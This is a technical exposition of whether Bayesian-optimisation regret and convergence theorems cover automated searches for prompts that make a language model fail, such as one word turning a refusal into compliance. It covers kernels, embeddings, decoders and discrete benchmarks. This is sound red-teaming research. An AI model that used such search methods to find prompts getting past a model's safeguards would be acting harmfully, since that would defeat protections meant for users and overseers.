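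Ignoring logarithms can also be misleading. With noisy scores and a Gaussian kernel, the average-regret bound of Wang and colleagues is proportional to T^(−1/4)(log T)^((d+2)/2). Without the logarithmic factor, halving the bound seems to take 16 times as many queries in any dimension. With that factor included, if the constant is 1 and d = 16, the bound is about 6 million after 1,000 queries. It does not fall below 1 until about 10⁸² queries, so it is uninformative before then for a score between 0 and 1.

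### Upper confidence bounds on a finite set

Proofs for noisy scores on a box usually replace the box with a fine grid and then bound the error at the grid points, a step that a finite set of prompts doesn't need. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) proves a regret bound for finite sets that many later papers build on. The bound applies to the upper-confidence-bound rule, which queries the input with the highest m(x) + √β s(x).

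The theorem assumes that f comes from a Gaussian process with a known kernel and that the noise is normal with known variance λ. Under this model, the score at one input lies more than √β standard deviations from its predicted mean with probability at most e^(−β/2). The tester needs this limit to hold for all N inputs at every query, with probability at least 1 − δ. Adding up the individual chances of error shows that this choice at query t is enough:

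β_t = 2 log(N t² π²/(6δ)).

The true maximum is then no higher than the upper confidence bound at the maximiser. That bound is no higher than the one at the chosen input, so the regret of the query is at most 2√β_t s.

The size of the set enters β only through its logarithm. For prompts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, log N is about 216. At query 1,000 with δ = 0.05, √β is 21.6 for this prompt space and 7.3 for a pool of 10,000 prompts, so the confidence intervals are only three times as wide for a set 10⁹⁰ times as large. Comparable proofs for a box have slightly wider intervals because they use a grid that can be larger still. After 1,000 queries in 16 dimensions, the grid that Wang and colleagues use can easily have 10¹¹⁵ points, with a logarithm of 265.

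A multiplier of 21.6 would make the rule choose almost entirely by uncertainty. In experiments, Srinivas and colleagues found that the search improved when they divided β by 5, but the guarantee does not hold for the smaller value. The rule and expected improvement performed about equally well on temperature readings from 46 sensors, so the theory for the rule may be a rough guide to expected improvement, although its theorems do not cover expected improvement.

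### Information gain

The 2√β s bound on a query's regret is useful only if s becomes small, and information gain determines how soon that must happen. It is the mutual information between f and the observed scores, that is, the reduction in uncertainty about f that the scores bring. For a set of queries with kernel table K, it equals

½ log det(I + K/λ).

Suppose, as in the earlier noise example, that each score has a prior standard deviation of 0.40 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.30. The gain from one query is then 0.51. Querying two prompts gives a gain of 1.02 if their scores are uncorrelated, but only 0.82 if the correlation is 0.9, because the second query partly repeats information from the first.

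The maximum information gain γ_T is the most that any T queries can achieve. The total gain from a sequence of queries is also the sum of ½ log(1 + s²/λ), with each s taken just before its query. If γ_T is small, most of these standard deviations must therefore be small. Adding up the regrets gives, for scores scaled so that σ = 1,

average regret ≤ √(C β_T γ_T / T), with C = 8/log(1 + 1/λ).

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound tends to zero only if γ_T grows more slowly than T. If the scores of all prompts are independent, γ_T is proportional to T until every prompt has been queried. In the example, the bound on average regret is then about 17 after 1,000 queries and does not fall, although the score cannot exceed 1. This agrees with the hidden-failure limit. An enormous set of prompts is manageable if their scores are strongly correlated, but without correlation the size of the set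 determines how many queries are needed.

A simple calculation covers many kernels. If the kernel table never has more than r nonzero eigenvalues, then

γ_T ≤ (r/2) log(1 + Tσ²/(rλ)),

because the eigenvalues add up to Tσ² and the determinant is largest when they are equal. The number r is at most N, and for a linear kernel it is at most the number of features.

For Matérn kernels on a box, better proofs have greatly tightened the published bounds on γ_T without any change to the search rule. Srinivas and colleagues showed that γ_T grows no faster than T^(d(d+1)/(2ν+d(d+1))), up to logarithmic factors. With d = 16 and ν = 2.5, halving the resulting bound on average regret takes about 10³³ times as many queries. Vakili and Khezeli (2020), in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, derived tighter bounds from the rate at which the kernel's eigenvalues decay. *Bayesian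 Analysis of Combinatorial Gaussian Process Bandits* (2023) reports the improved exponent as d/(2ν+d), with which halving the regret bound takes about 340 times as many queries.

*Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (Iwazaki, 2025) proves a tighter bound for functions drawn from a known Gaussian process. The proof uses the fact that queries concentrate as the search proceeds, so their information gain is smaller than the maximum. For sufficiently smooth Matérn kernels, average regret falls like T^(−1/2) up to logarithmic factors, so halving the bound takes about four times as many queries in any dimension. The constants may still depend heavily on d, and the result does not cover the worst function in a class.

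A tighter bound can still be too loose to be informative. For the Gaussian kernel, *Tighter Regret Lower Bound for Gaussian Process Bandits with Squared Exponential Kernel* (2026) divides the older bound on information gain, (log T)^(d+1), by (log log T)^d. After 1,000 queries in 16 dimensions, and with constants of 1, this lowers the bound from about 2 × 10¹⁴ to about 5 × 10⁹. That is still far above 511, the information gain from 1,000 completely independent scores in the example above.

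A tester with a fixed pool can estimate γ_T directly instead of using these formulas. Information gain depends on which prompts the tester queries, not on their scores, so the tester can make this estimate before the first query. Finding the T prompts that maximize information gain is NP-hard, but Srinivas and colleagues show that repeatedly picking the prompt with the highest standard deviation achieves at least 63% of the maximum. Dividing the information gain of the prompts picked this way by 0.63 gives an upper bound on γ_T for that pool and kernel.

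### Bounds that grow with the number of combinations

Wan, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Think Global and Act Local*, study inputs made of several categorical variables, such as the choice of one pesticide at each of 25 stations. A prompt of fixed length has the same form, with one variable per position and one value per token. Their kernel is

k(x, x′) = exp[(1/L) Σ ℓᵢ δ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ)],

where L is the number of variables and δ is 1 if the two inputs agree in variable i and 0 otherwise. Here a larger ℓᵢ means that the variable has more influence.

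The maximum information gain of this kernel is of order Ñ log T, where Ñ is the product of the numbers of choices for each variable. For 20 tokens, Ñ is about 10⁹⁴. The proof first derives n log T for a single variable with n values. It then treats every combination of several variables as one value of a single large variable, which ignores any similarity between combinations that share most of their values. The resulting bound is no better than the bound for a kernel that treats all prompts as independent.

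A proof that used the similarities between prompts would give a smaller bound, but one still too large for a typical budget. For example, in a set of 50,000 prompts that each repeat a different token 20 times, no two prompts match in any position. The kernel therefore gives every pair the same correlation, which is e^(−1), or 0.37, if every ℓᵢ is 1. The information gain from querying these prompts then grows in proportion to T, by at least 0.38 per query in the running example, until the tester has queried all 50,000. The same happens with any kernel that compares prompts only by the positions at which their tokens match, as long as prompts with no match are not perfectly correlated.

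The regret theorem of Wan and colleagues bounds the average regret of the local maxima found over I restarts, rather than the regret over individual queries, and each restart may use many queries. Their method searches a trust region, which contains all inputs that differ from the best one in at most a certain number of variables. The region grows after successes and shrinks after repeated failures. When it becomes too small, the method restarts around a new centre, which it chooses by applying the upper-confidence-bound rule to a second surrogate fitted to the best inputs of earlier regions.

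Wan and colleagues' implementation uses expected improvement to choose the queries inside each region, but their proof uses none of its properties. The proof assumes that the local surrogate is accurate once the region is small, which they concede is true only in the limit of many observations. It also assumes that some function drawn from the second surrogate's prior passes through all the local maxima of f and has the same global maximum. The theorem sets β from log N, as Srinivas and colleagues do, while the implementation fixes √β at 1.96.

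Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their information-gain bounds grow exponentially with the number of variables. They think the exponential terms may be impossible to remove "without a strict assumption", because the problem is a noisy version of an NP-hard one. NP-hardness concerns computation, but the hidden-failure limit supports the same conclusion for the number of queries. *Combinatorial Bayesian Optimization with Random Mapping Functions to Convex Polytopes* (2020) also proves an upper-confidence-bound guarantee that weakens as the number of combinations grows.

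Hua, Swersey and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Server Locations for Stochastic Emergency Service Systems*, obtain a similar bound for placing ambulances. Each of N candidate sites either has an ambulance or does not, and the information term is of order 2^N log V after V restarts. With two choices per site, the product of the numbers of choices is 2^N, so this matches the bound of Wan and colleagues. Both bounds rely on using confidence bounds to choose the restarts.

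In the case study by Hua and colleagues, the search performed far better than such a bound guarantees. St. Paul has nine ambulances and 17 possible stations, which allow 24,310 layouts. The search found the best layout within 80 evaluations in all ten runs, and Hua and colleagues confirmed it by checking every layout. With a constant of 1, the information term 2¹⁷ log V exceeds V, the number of restarts, until V reaches about 1.9 million. Mean response time probably changes gradually as one ambulance moves, which makes the problem far easier than finding one isolated failure.

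### Scores that depend on a few features

The tester has to assume more about the failure score to get a useful bound. The table gives the number of queries after which the bound on average regret falls to 0.1 under several assumptions. These figures come from the theorem of Srinivas and colleagues and the eigenvalue bound on γ_T, with a prior standard deviation of 0.40, a noise standard deviation of 0.30 and δ = 0.05.

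| Assumption about 20-token prompts | Largest r | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 10⁹⁴ | about 10¹⁰⁰ |
| Two known positions matter, in any combination | 2.5 billion | about 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Each position contributes separately | about 1 million | about 5 × 10¹¹ |
| Linear in 10 known features | 10 | about 4 million |

If f is linear in r features, γ_T is of order r log T, and average regret falls as √(r log N/T), up to further logarithms. Halving the bound therefore takes about four times as many queries, regardless of prompt length. The figure of 4 million queries is very pessimistic, since ordinary least squares needs only about 360 well-chosen queries to predict every prompt's score with a standard error of at most 0.05.

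An ordinary query budget would therefore be enough if failure scores were linear in a few features, but they probably are not. Srinivas and colleagues say that assuming linearity in a fixed set of features is often too strict in practice. A well-trained model scores near 0 on most prompts and may fail only when a prompt combines a dangerous topic with a particular framing, as in the earlier example of a story about a weapon. A linear score can represent this only if one of the features describes the combination, and the tester would have to know about the combination to include that feature.

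A weaker assumption is that only a few of many possible features matter, and which ones need not be known. Hua and colleagues use a linear model with D terms, one for each site and each pair of sites. If only s₀ terms are nonzero and their absolute values sum to at most W, the average regret of their Thompson-sampling method is of order s₀W√((log D)/T) after T queries. A model with a term for each token in each position and each pair of these has about 5 × 10¹¹ terms, but log D is only about 27. With s₀ = 10, W = 1 and a constant of 1, the bound falls to 0.1 after about 270,000 queries.

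For prompts, however, another of the theorem's conditions cancels most of this reduction. The queries made so far must determine the effect of every term, which is impossible if some pair of tokens has never appeared together. Any two positions allow 50,000², or 2.5 billion, pairs of tokens, and each query tests only one of them, so the condition can't hold until at least 2.5 billion queries have been made. Describing prompts by 50 yes-or-no properties, such as whether they mention a weapon or imitate a news report, reduces D to 1,276 and makes the condition much easier to meet, but the score must then depend only on those properties.

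### Additive effects and relevant positions

An additive score is a sum g₁(x₁) + … + g_L(x_L), where each term depends on the token in one position. The score is linear in a set of indicators, one for each token in each position, so r is the sum of the numbers of token choices at each position, about a million, rather than their product. Average regret again falls like T^(−1/2) up to logarithms, but with a factor of √r, or about 1,000. Without noise, a tester could find the maximum with 999,981 queries by trying every token in each position while holding the other positions fixed.

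The effects of words in ordinary language are not additive. The word "kill" has a different effect in a question about a computer process than in one about a neighbour. Inserting a word at the start of a prompt also moves every later token to a new position, and an additive model has separate terms for each position. Allowing interactions between pairs of positions would help with the first problem, but it raises r to about 5 × 10¹¹. Some methods let small groups of variables interact and try to learn the groups from the data, which Wan and colleagues describe as often very expensive.

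The tester might instead assume that only k of the L positions matter, and that those k can interact in any way. This reduces the number of distinct cases from V^L to V^k. Not knowing which positions matter widens the confidence intervals only slightly, since there are only 190 ways to choose two positions out of 20, which adds about 5 to the logarithm. But V^k is still 2.5 billion for k = 2. If just one pair of tokens causes a failure, even a tester who knows the two positions needs about 1.25 billion queries on average to find it.

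Deshwal, Ament and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization over High-Dimensional Combinatorial Spaces via Dictionary-based Embeddings*, reduce the number of distinct cases in another way. They describe a string of d binary values by the number of places where it differs from each of m reference strings, so many strings share a description. For d = 60 and m = 4, there are at most 923,521 descriptions for about 10¹⁸ strings. Reducing the dimension alone does not reduce the number of cases, since a random projection onto a single real number almost surely gives every string a different value.

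In Deshwal and colleagues' regret bound, the number of descriptions replaces N inside the logarithm, which reduces the logarithm from 42 to 14 in this example. The information gain also depends on m. With ν = 2.5 and the newer Matérn exponent, halving the bound takes about 12 times as many queries for m = 4 and about 10¹⁶ times as many for m = 128. Their experiments use 128 reference strings, but on one problem with 60 variables the fitted surrogate relied mainly on four of them. Their theorem applies to the upper-confidence-bound rule with a fixed set of reference strings, whereas their software uses expected improvement and draws new reference strings before every query.

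They also warn that fewer descriptions make the surrogate easier to fit but possibly less accurate. For prompts, the loss of accuracy may be serious because the number of differing tokens is a doubtful measure of similarity.

A tester can make such assumptions more plausible by restricting the search. A template with five slots and ten options for each has 100,000 prompts, but by construction only five choices matter. An additive model of it has r = 46. According to *Bayesian optimization on amortized search space* (2026), restricting the search can reduce the information gain, but it also adds a bias term to the regret bound. This term is the gap between the best value in the full space and the best value in the restricted one. If the highest score in the template is 0.2 and a prompt outside it scores 0.9, the regret stays at 0.7 or more however long the search runs.

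## Turning text into vectors: whether the continuous theorem then applies

A common reply to these difficulties is to turn each prompt into a vector, a list of real numbers, and search among the vectors. A neural network called an encoder can compute such a vector, called an embedding, for any prompt. Vectors have distances between them, so Matérn and Gaussian kernels work on them without modification. But the convergence theorem also depends on which vectors the search may query, how the score changes between them, and whether the kernel stays fixed.

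### Embedding a pool of prompts

The simplest design uses a fixed pool of prompts. The tester encodes each prompt as a vector, fits the surrogate to the vectors of the tested prompts, and queries the prompt whose vector has the highest expected improvement. The search can query only the vectors of prompts in the pool, not the points between them, so the domain is still a finite set, even though each vector has 768 coordinates.

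Vazquez and Bect's theorem formally applies to a finite set of prompt vectors. A finite set is compact, and every function on it is continuous. If no two prompts share a vector and the kernel is strictly positive definite, every function on the pool is also in the RKHS. But the theorem only proves that the queries become dense, which in a finite set means that the search eventually queries every point. The finite-set argument already guaranteed this without any embedding.

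An embedding can still help the search find a failure long before it has tested the whole pool. Bull proves a convergence rate by covering the domain with small balls and counting the queries in each, and the same argument works for a pool of points inside a box. The resulting bound depends on the norm of f, which can be very large if the encoder gives similar vectors to prompts with different scores.

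### Similar vectors with different scores

The inner product of the RKHS gives a simple lower limit on the norm. For any f in the space, f(x) = ⟨f, k_x⟩, where k_x is the copy of the kernel centred at x. Subtracting the same equation for y and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|f(x) − f(y)| = |⟨f, k_x − k_y⟩| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖k_x − k_y‖.

The squared length of k_x − k_y is k(x, x) + k(y, y) − 2k(x, y). If the kernel is scaled so that k(x, x) = 1 everywhere, then

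|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖f‖ √(2 − 2k(x, y)).

Suppose a model refuses a request but complies when one word changes, so the two prompts score 0 and 1. If the encoder places the prompts so close together that the kernel value k between them is 0.9999, then √(2 − 2k) is 0.0141 and the score function's norm must be at least 71. A Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5 gives this k when the distance between the vectors is about 1% of the length-scale. The constant factor in Bull's bound then exceeds 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

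With a prior mean of zero and no noise, the surrogate also extrapolates the steep rise between the two prompts. One length-scale beyond the failing prompt, in the same direction, it predicts a score of about 32, although no score can exceed 1. The search would waste queries correcting such predictions. Software usually avoids this by fitting a shorter length-scale or treating the conflict as noise, but then each score provides less information about similar prompts.

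A rougher kernel reduces the norm required. At the same distance, a Matérn kernel with ν = ½ has k = 0.989, so the norm need only be about 7. However, the guaranteed convergence rate is slower.

Ranković and Schwaller (2025), in *GOLLuM*, give some evidence that the fit between the vectors and the scores matters in practice. They searched 3,955 chemical reactions for high yields, using language models to turn a templated text description of each reaction into a vector. Across 14 fixed representations, including some designed for chemistry, the ratio of the surrogate's fitted length-scale to the average distance between vectors had a correlation of 0.92 with the share of the best reactions found in 50 iterations. The surrogate's accuracy in predicting yields was less strongly correlated with success. The result agrees with the norm inequality, since a long length-scale fits well only if nearby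 vectors have similar outcomes. However, yields may vary more gradually than a language model's failures.

### Searching vectors and decoding them into text

To search a truly continuous domain, the tester needs a way to turn any vector back into text. A decoder is a neural network that assigns each text x a probability p(x | z) given the vector z. *Time-Aware Latent Space Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes the usual deterministic version, which picks the most probable text:

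Γ(z) = the x for which p(x | z) is highest.

The tester uses expected improvement to choose a vector z from a box, uses the decoder to turn z into the text Γ(z), and runs the model on that text. The tester then adds the score to the surrogate's data at z.

*InstructZero* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to prompts. It searches for instructions that make a language model perform well, but the same procedure works with a failure score. The search chooses a short vector, which a fixed random matrix expands into a soft prompt, a set of vectors that an open-source language model accepts in place of words. The open-source model uses the soft prompt and a few worked examples of the task to write an instruction in ordinary language. The tested model then follows this instruction on a set of validation questions, and its accuracy is the score.

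*DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) changes the goal from average performance to performance under the least favourable weighting of the tasks within set limits. It searches over vectors with 10 coordinates and chooses them using upper confidence bounds instead of expected improvement. An evolutionary algorithm looks for the 25 highest-rated vectors in each round, so the maximisation isn't exact. Accuracy at rewriting sentences formally rose from 61% to between 85% and 90% according to the abstract, but from 63% to 68% according to the results section. The average over 32 tasks rose from 71.9% to 75.6%, with 18 tasks improving and 6 getting worse.

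*Use Your INSTINCT*, another successor, replaces the Gaussian process with a neural network. It argues that Gaussian processes are not flexible enough to model how a language model's performance depends on its instructions.

### Jumps where the text changes

A box of vectors is compact and has an interior, and a Matérn kernel on it has the no-empty-ball property. But the theorem's assumption about the score fails, because the score is not a continuous function of the vector. Let h(z) = f(Γ(z)) be the score of the text decoded from the vector z. There are finitely many texts up to a given length, so h takes finitely many values. A continuous function on a box that takes two different values also takes every value in between. So h can be continuous only if every text the decoder can produce has the same score, in which case a search would be pointless.

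This rules out both versions of the theorem. As Vazquez and Bect note, a continuous kernel has only continuous functions in its RKHS. Functions drawn from a Matérn prior are continuous with probability one. The norm inequality leads to the same conclusion. Two vectors on opposite sides of a jump can be arbitrarily close, and as they get closer, k(x, y) approaches 1 and the norm required for the jump grows without limit.

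Even so, dense queries would be enough to find a failure. Suppose the decoder's probabilities vary continuously with z, and at some vector a failing text is strictly more probable than any other. That text is then the most probable throughout a small ball around the vector, and a dense sequence of queries must eventually enter the ball.

But nobody has proved that expected improvement makes dense queries when the score has jumps. Vazquez and Bect's proof relies on two conditions that h doesn't meet. The scores of queries that converge on a point must approach the score at that point, and the score function must have a finite norm, which keeps the predicted mean at an unvisited point from falling too low.

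The search also loses the finite-set guarantee, which depended on never testing the same prompt twice. Infinitely many vectors can decode to the same text, and the surrogate treats the score at each new vector as uncertain even if the tester already knows the text's score. The search might therefore keep choosing new vectors without ever producing a new prompt. Reusing the stored score avoids running the model again, but it doesn't stop the search from repeating prompts.

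Making a tenth of the queries uniformly random solves this problem, because the queries are then dense in the box with probability one for any score function. If the vectors that decode to failing texts fill one ten-thousandth of the box, finding one by random queries alone takes an average of 10,000 of them, or about 100,000 queries in total. Expected improvement may find a failure sooner, but the guarantee comes entirely from the random queries.

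InstructZero's kernel suggests another solution. As Li describes it, the kernel is

k(p, p′) = λ l(p, p′) + (1 − λ) s(v, v′),

where l compares the vectors p and p′, s compares the instructions v and v′ that they produce, and λ lies between 0 and 1. The second term lets the surrogate's predictions jump where the instruction changes. It also makes the kernel itself discontinuous in p, so Vazquez and Bect's theorem still doesn't apply. At λ = 0, all vectors that produce the same instruction count as one input, and the search is once again over a finite set of texts.

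### Decoders that choose text at random

Many decoders draw a text at random from p(x | z) instead of taking the most probable one. The average score at z is then the sum of p(x | z)f(x) over all texts x. This average is continuous in z if the probabilities are, so random decoding removes the jumps and may even make the average smooth enough to lie in a Matérn RKHS.

However, the same vector now gives different texts with different scores, so the theorems for exact scores don't apply. Moss, Ober and Diethe point out in *Return of the Latent Space COWBOYS* (2025) that an ordinary Gaussian process can only treat these differences as noise or overfit to them. The noise isn't normally distributed, and its variance depends on the vector, as with pass-or-fail grading.

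Averaging can also hide failures. If one in fifty texts drawn from a vector scores 1 and the rest are harmless and score 0, the vector's average score is 0.02, which makes the search less likely to return to it. However, the tester keeps every text drawn, so a failure that appears only once is still found.

Moss and colleagues give another reason why surrogates fit poorly in a decoder's vector space. The neural network can distort distances, so neighbouring vectors may not have similar scores even if similar texts do. Moss and colleagues therefore fit the surrogate to the structures themselves (molecules, in their experiments) and use the decoder only to generate candidates. Like Ancilli and colleagues, they aim to draw candidates at random, in proportion to how probable a structure is and how likely it is to beat the incumbent, so the finite-set argument applies under the same conditions.

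### Text that no vector produces

Even an exhaustive search of the box can find only the texts that the decoder produces there. Long, Cartis and Fink Shustin (2025), in *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Bayesian Optimization*, split the simple regret accordingly:

regret = (max h − best score found) + (max f − max h).

More queries don't reduce the second term, which the paper calls the representation gap, just as they don't reduce the bias from restricting a search to a template.

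Long and colleagues use Bull's theorem to prove that expected improvement reduces the first term at the rate n^(−1/d), where d is the number of coordinates in the search. They assume a fixed decoder whose output is a vector of real numbers that changes gradually with z. They also assume that h lies in the RKHS of a Matérn kernel with fixed parameters, that the scores are exact, and that the search maximises expected improvement exactly. A text decoder doesn't meet the condition on h, so this rate does not carry over to prompts, although the split into two terms holds for any decoder.

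They also bound the representation gap, using the decoder's measured error when it reconstructs a fresh sample of inputs. But the bound includes the distance from the decoder's training data to the true maximiser, which the tester doesn't know. That distance could be large for a failure that resembles nothing in the training data.

A search over ten coordinates cannot reach most prompts of 50 tokens. Stored as 32-bit numbers, the coordinates have at most 2³²⁰ possible combinations, or about 10⁹⁶, while there are about 10²³⁵ such prompts. Nearly all the missing prompts are gibberish, but a search for the worst input would have to include gibberish too.

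The choice of box can also exclude ordinary text. A common type of decoder learns from vectors that follow a standard normal distribution, and in d dimensions nearly all such vectors lie at a distance of about √d from the centre. With 128 coordinates, that distance is about 11.3, which a box running from −1 to 1 in every coordinate reaches only at its corners. Moss and colleagues found that one 128-dimensional encoder placed 95% of a sample of its training data in a shell 0.06 thick. A larger box would contain the shell, but also a large volume of vectors that decode to nothing useful.

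Retraining the decoder during the search may close some of the gap, but it changes both the function h and the coordinates, so Long and colleagues' guarantee no longer holds. They describe an earlier proof by Grosnit and others that allows retraining. That proof assumes that after enough retraining some vector decodes to the true maximiser with probability approaching one, which is close to assuming the representation problem is solved.

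### Features defined by a language model

In *Embedding by Elicitation*, Lin, Letham and colleagues (2026) search for good system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Their method, ReElicit, has a language model define a few features, typically two or three, and uses neither a large embedding nor a specially trained decoder. They argue that a surrogate with thousands of coordinates learns almost nothing from a few dozen scores, and that a general-purpose embedding mostly describes features unrelated to performance.

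In each round, the language model is given the task and the earlier prompts with their scores, and it proposes several sets of features. It then rates every tested prompt from 0 to 1 on each feature, without access to the scores. ReElicit keeps the set of features that best predicts held-out scores and fits a new Gaussian process to it, with a Matérn kernel at ν = 2.5. A version of expected improvement for noisy scores chooses five sets of target ratings, such as 0.8 on one feature and 0.3 on another. The language model writes a prompt for each set, rates it, and revises it to bring its ratings closer to the target.

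On a sarcasm-detection task, the first features measured how explicitly a prompt listed cues for sarcasm and how strongly it emphasised the speaker's intent. By the third round, the language model had replaced the second feature with one measuring how simple the task description was, and the mean squared prediction error had fallen from 0.061 to 0.020.

Lin and colleagues tested ReElicit on ten tasks, with 30 prompt evaluations per run and 30 runs per task. On every task it was the best of five methods or not significantly worse than the best. It reached 76.8% accuracy on Boolean expressions, compared with 71.9% for the next best method. On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, it reached 57.1%, while sampling prompts from a language model reached 59.5%.

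Expected improvement contributed little to these results. Replacing its targets with random ones lowered final accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average, and removing the revision step lowered it by 0.9. Both effects were statistically significant, but the language model's ability to write sensible prompts probably accounts for much more of the performance.

### A kernel that changes with the features

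If g_t(x) is the list of ratings that prompt x receives in round t, the kernel between two prompts in that round is

k_t(x, x′) = k(g_t(x), g_t(x′)).

Changing the features changes the kernel, and therefore the RKHS and the norm of the failure score f. The score may vary smoothly and have a small norm under one set of features, but if the next set gives the same ratings to two prompts with very different scores, f isn't in the new RKHS. This can easily happen with so few features. If the language model gives ratings to one decimal place, two features can distinguish only 121 groups of prompts.

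Vazquez and Bect's proof uses a single set of coordinates for all queries. Uncertainty is low near earlier queries and remains at points that no query approaches. If the features change between rounds, the correlation between two prompts may fall from 0.99 to 0.3, and uncertainty that earlier queries removed can return. Uncertainty may also drop suddenly for a prompt that had seemed unlike everything tested.

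Some proofs allow the kernel to change. Bull's proof lets a tester refit the length-scales within fixed bounds, provided the tester also uses a corrected scale estimate or makes a share of the queries at random. This works because all the kernels in that range have the same functions in their RKHS, and a function's norm changes by at most a fixed factor between kernels. No such limit on the norm applies when a language model invents new features.

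In ReElicit, each new feature set largely preserved the previous set's arrangement of the same prompts. Lin and colleagues measured the similarity between successive arrangements on a scale where 1 means identical apart from rotation and overall size, and the average was 0.81. But a proof that assumes a fixed kernel doesn't cover even modest changes.

Their own theorem concerns the quality of the features, not the convergence of the search. It supposes that an ideal embedding exists under which f has norm at most B, and that in round t every prompt's ratings lie within a distance η_t of the ideal ones. If a prompt is within δ of the best under the closest approximation to f that the current features allow, its true score is within

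δ + 2BLη_t

of the maximum. Here L limits how fast the kernel functions change with distance. The theorem doesn't show that the search achieves a small δ or that η_t shrinks over time.

The bound can also be too loose to be useful. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5, the norm inequality gives L = 1.29 divided by the length-scale. With B = 3, a length-scale of 0.5 and ratings within 0.05 of the ideal, the second term alone is 0.77.

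A tester could restore a fixed kernel by keeping the features from the first round. Vazquez and Bect's theorem allows kernel parameters fitted to a first batch of queries, and the same reasoning covers the features. Freezing the features seems to have little effect on accuracy, since it lowered ReElicit's final accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But freezing doesn't satisfy the theorem's other assumptions. Different prompts with the same ratings can still have different scores, and the language model's prompts only approximately match the ratings that the search selects.

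### Training the embedding with the surrogate

A tester with a pool can also train the embedding itself on the scores. In *GOLLuM*, Ranković and Schwaller add a small number of trainable parameters to a language model, or a trainable layer after it, and fit them together with the kernel's parameters. The fit maximises the likelihood of the observed scores,

log p(y) = −½(yᵀK⁻¹y + log det K + n log 2π),

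where K depends on the embedding. This tends to move inputs with similar scores closer together and inputs with different scores further apart. On the chemical reactions, the share of the top 5% found within 50 iterations rose from 24% with fixed embeddings to 43%.

Joint training addresses the problem of similar vectors with different scores. If it lowers the correlation between the two prompts in the earlier example from 0.9999 to 0.5, the smallest possible norm falls from 71 to 1. But it can separate only prompts that the tester has already queried, so an untested failure may still lie very close to a group of harmless prompts.

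Researchers disagree about how well joint training works with few observations. Moss and colleagues warn that a network with many parameters can easily overfit a small data set, and Long and colleagues cite experiments by Siivola and others in which separate training gave better results. Ranković and Schwaller, however, report consistent gains from joint training across 19 chemistry benchmarks.

Fitting the embedding can go wrong in failure search because the first scores may all be 0. With a prior mean of zero, yᵀK⁻¹y is then zero for every embedding, so the likelihood is highest when det K is smallest. The fit can shrink det K by placing all the tested prompts at nearly the same point, and the surrogate then predicts that similar prompts are harmless with too little uncertainty. The tester can prevent this by leaving the embedding fixed until some prompt scores above 0.

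The fixed-kernel theorem doesn't cover joint training, because training changes the embedding, but the finite-set guarantee can still hold when the search is over a finite pool. The argument for that guarantee allows a new kernel after every query, so under the same conditions the search eventually tests every prompt in the pool, however badly the training goes.

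## Experiments on discrete problems other than text

For inputs with twenty or more discrete variables, the regret bounds above guarantee nothing useful within a few hundred queries. Engineers still run searches on such inputs, often with good results. Their test problems include supply chains, logic puzzles, antibody design and image classifiers. In these problems, an input is a list of choices, much as a prompt is a list of tokens.

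### A search that stays close to the best input

Casmopolitan, the method of Wan and colleagues, performs far better than its regret bound suggests. It starts with 20 random queries, then searches the trust region described earlier, using a kernel that compares inputs by their matching variables. The trust region limits how many variables may differ from the best input. On a problem with 25 variables, the limit starts at 20. It falls by a third after 40 successive queries without improvement and rises by half after two successive improvements. When the limit reaches zero, the search restarts elsewhere.

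At these settings, the limit takes at least 280 unsuccessful queries to fall from 20 to zero. A run of 150 queries therefore never restarts, although the convergence proof depends on restarts.

The program also maximises expected improvement only approximately. It starts from the best input, changes one variable at random, and keeps the change if expected improvement rises. It stops after about 100 steps, repeats the process three times, and queries the best candidate it found.

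### Planning and logic problems

Wan and colleagues tested the method on three discrete problems. In the contamination problem, a food company decides at each stage of its supply chain whether to pay for a control measure. In the pest-control problem, the options at each stage are to use one of four pesticides or none. In weighted maximum satisfiability (MAXSAT), the aim is to set 60 true-or-false variables so that the logical conditions they satisfy have the largest total weight.

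| Problem | Variables | Possible settings | Casmopolitan's final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | 25, two options each | 3.4 × 10⁷ | Level with COMBO |
| Pest control | 25, five options each | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | Best |
| MAXSAT | 60, two options each | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | Level with COMBO |
| Pest control, 80 stages | 80, five options each | 8.3 × 10⁵⁵ | Compared only with variants of itself |

Casmopolitan generally improved faster than its competitors. The strongest of these was COMBO, an earlier Gaussian-process method for discrete inputs, which took two to three times as much computing time. The others included TPE and SMAC, which use different surrogates, and ordinary Bayesian optimisation with and without a limited search region. When Wan and colleagues added noise to the contamination scores, COMBO ended with a slightly better result than Casmopolitan.

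Runs on the contamination problem used at most 150 evaluations, or about one for every 220,000 possible settings. So few evaluations can be enough because similar settings tend to have similar scores. In MAXSAT this follows from the problem's definition, since changing one variable affects only the conditions that mention it. No comparable rule limits the effect of changing one word in a prompt.

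These results rank the methods but do not measure how far the best one was from the true optimum. Wan and colleagues measured this on a much smaller problem, the Branin function on a grid of 51 × 51 points. A kernel that only counts matches treats the value 10 as no more similar to 11 than to 50. When they replaced it with a kernel that uses the distance between values, the search found the optimum in all 20 runs and outperformed both COMBO and the matching kernel. The improvement came entirely from giving the surrogate information about which values were similar, and token numbers do not contain that information.

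Wan and colleagues also compared Casmopolitan with and without the limit on changes. The limit helped only slightly on the 25-stage pest problem (p = 0.043). It helped most on the 80-stage problem and on a test function with 100 binary and 100 continuous variables. They argue that a surrogate for the whole space leaves large regions uncertain, so the search uses too many queries exploring them.

### Failures of an image classifier

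In one experiment, Wan and colleagues searched for failures of an image classifier. They took 50 images that it labelled correctly and tried to make it give each of the nine wrong labels by slightly altering a few pixels. This made 450 cases, each limited to 250 queries. The search had to choose which pixels to alter and by how much, and the discrete choices alone had about 4 × 10⁴⁸ combinations.

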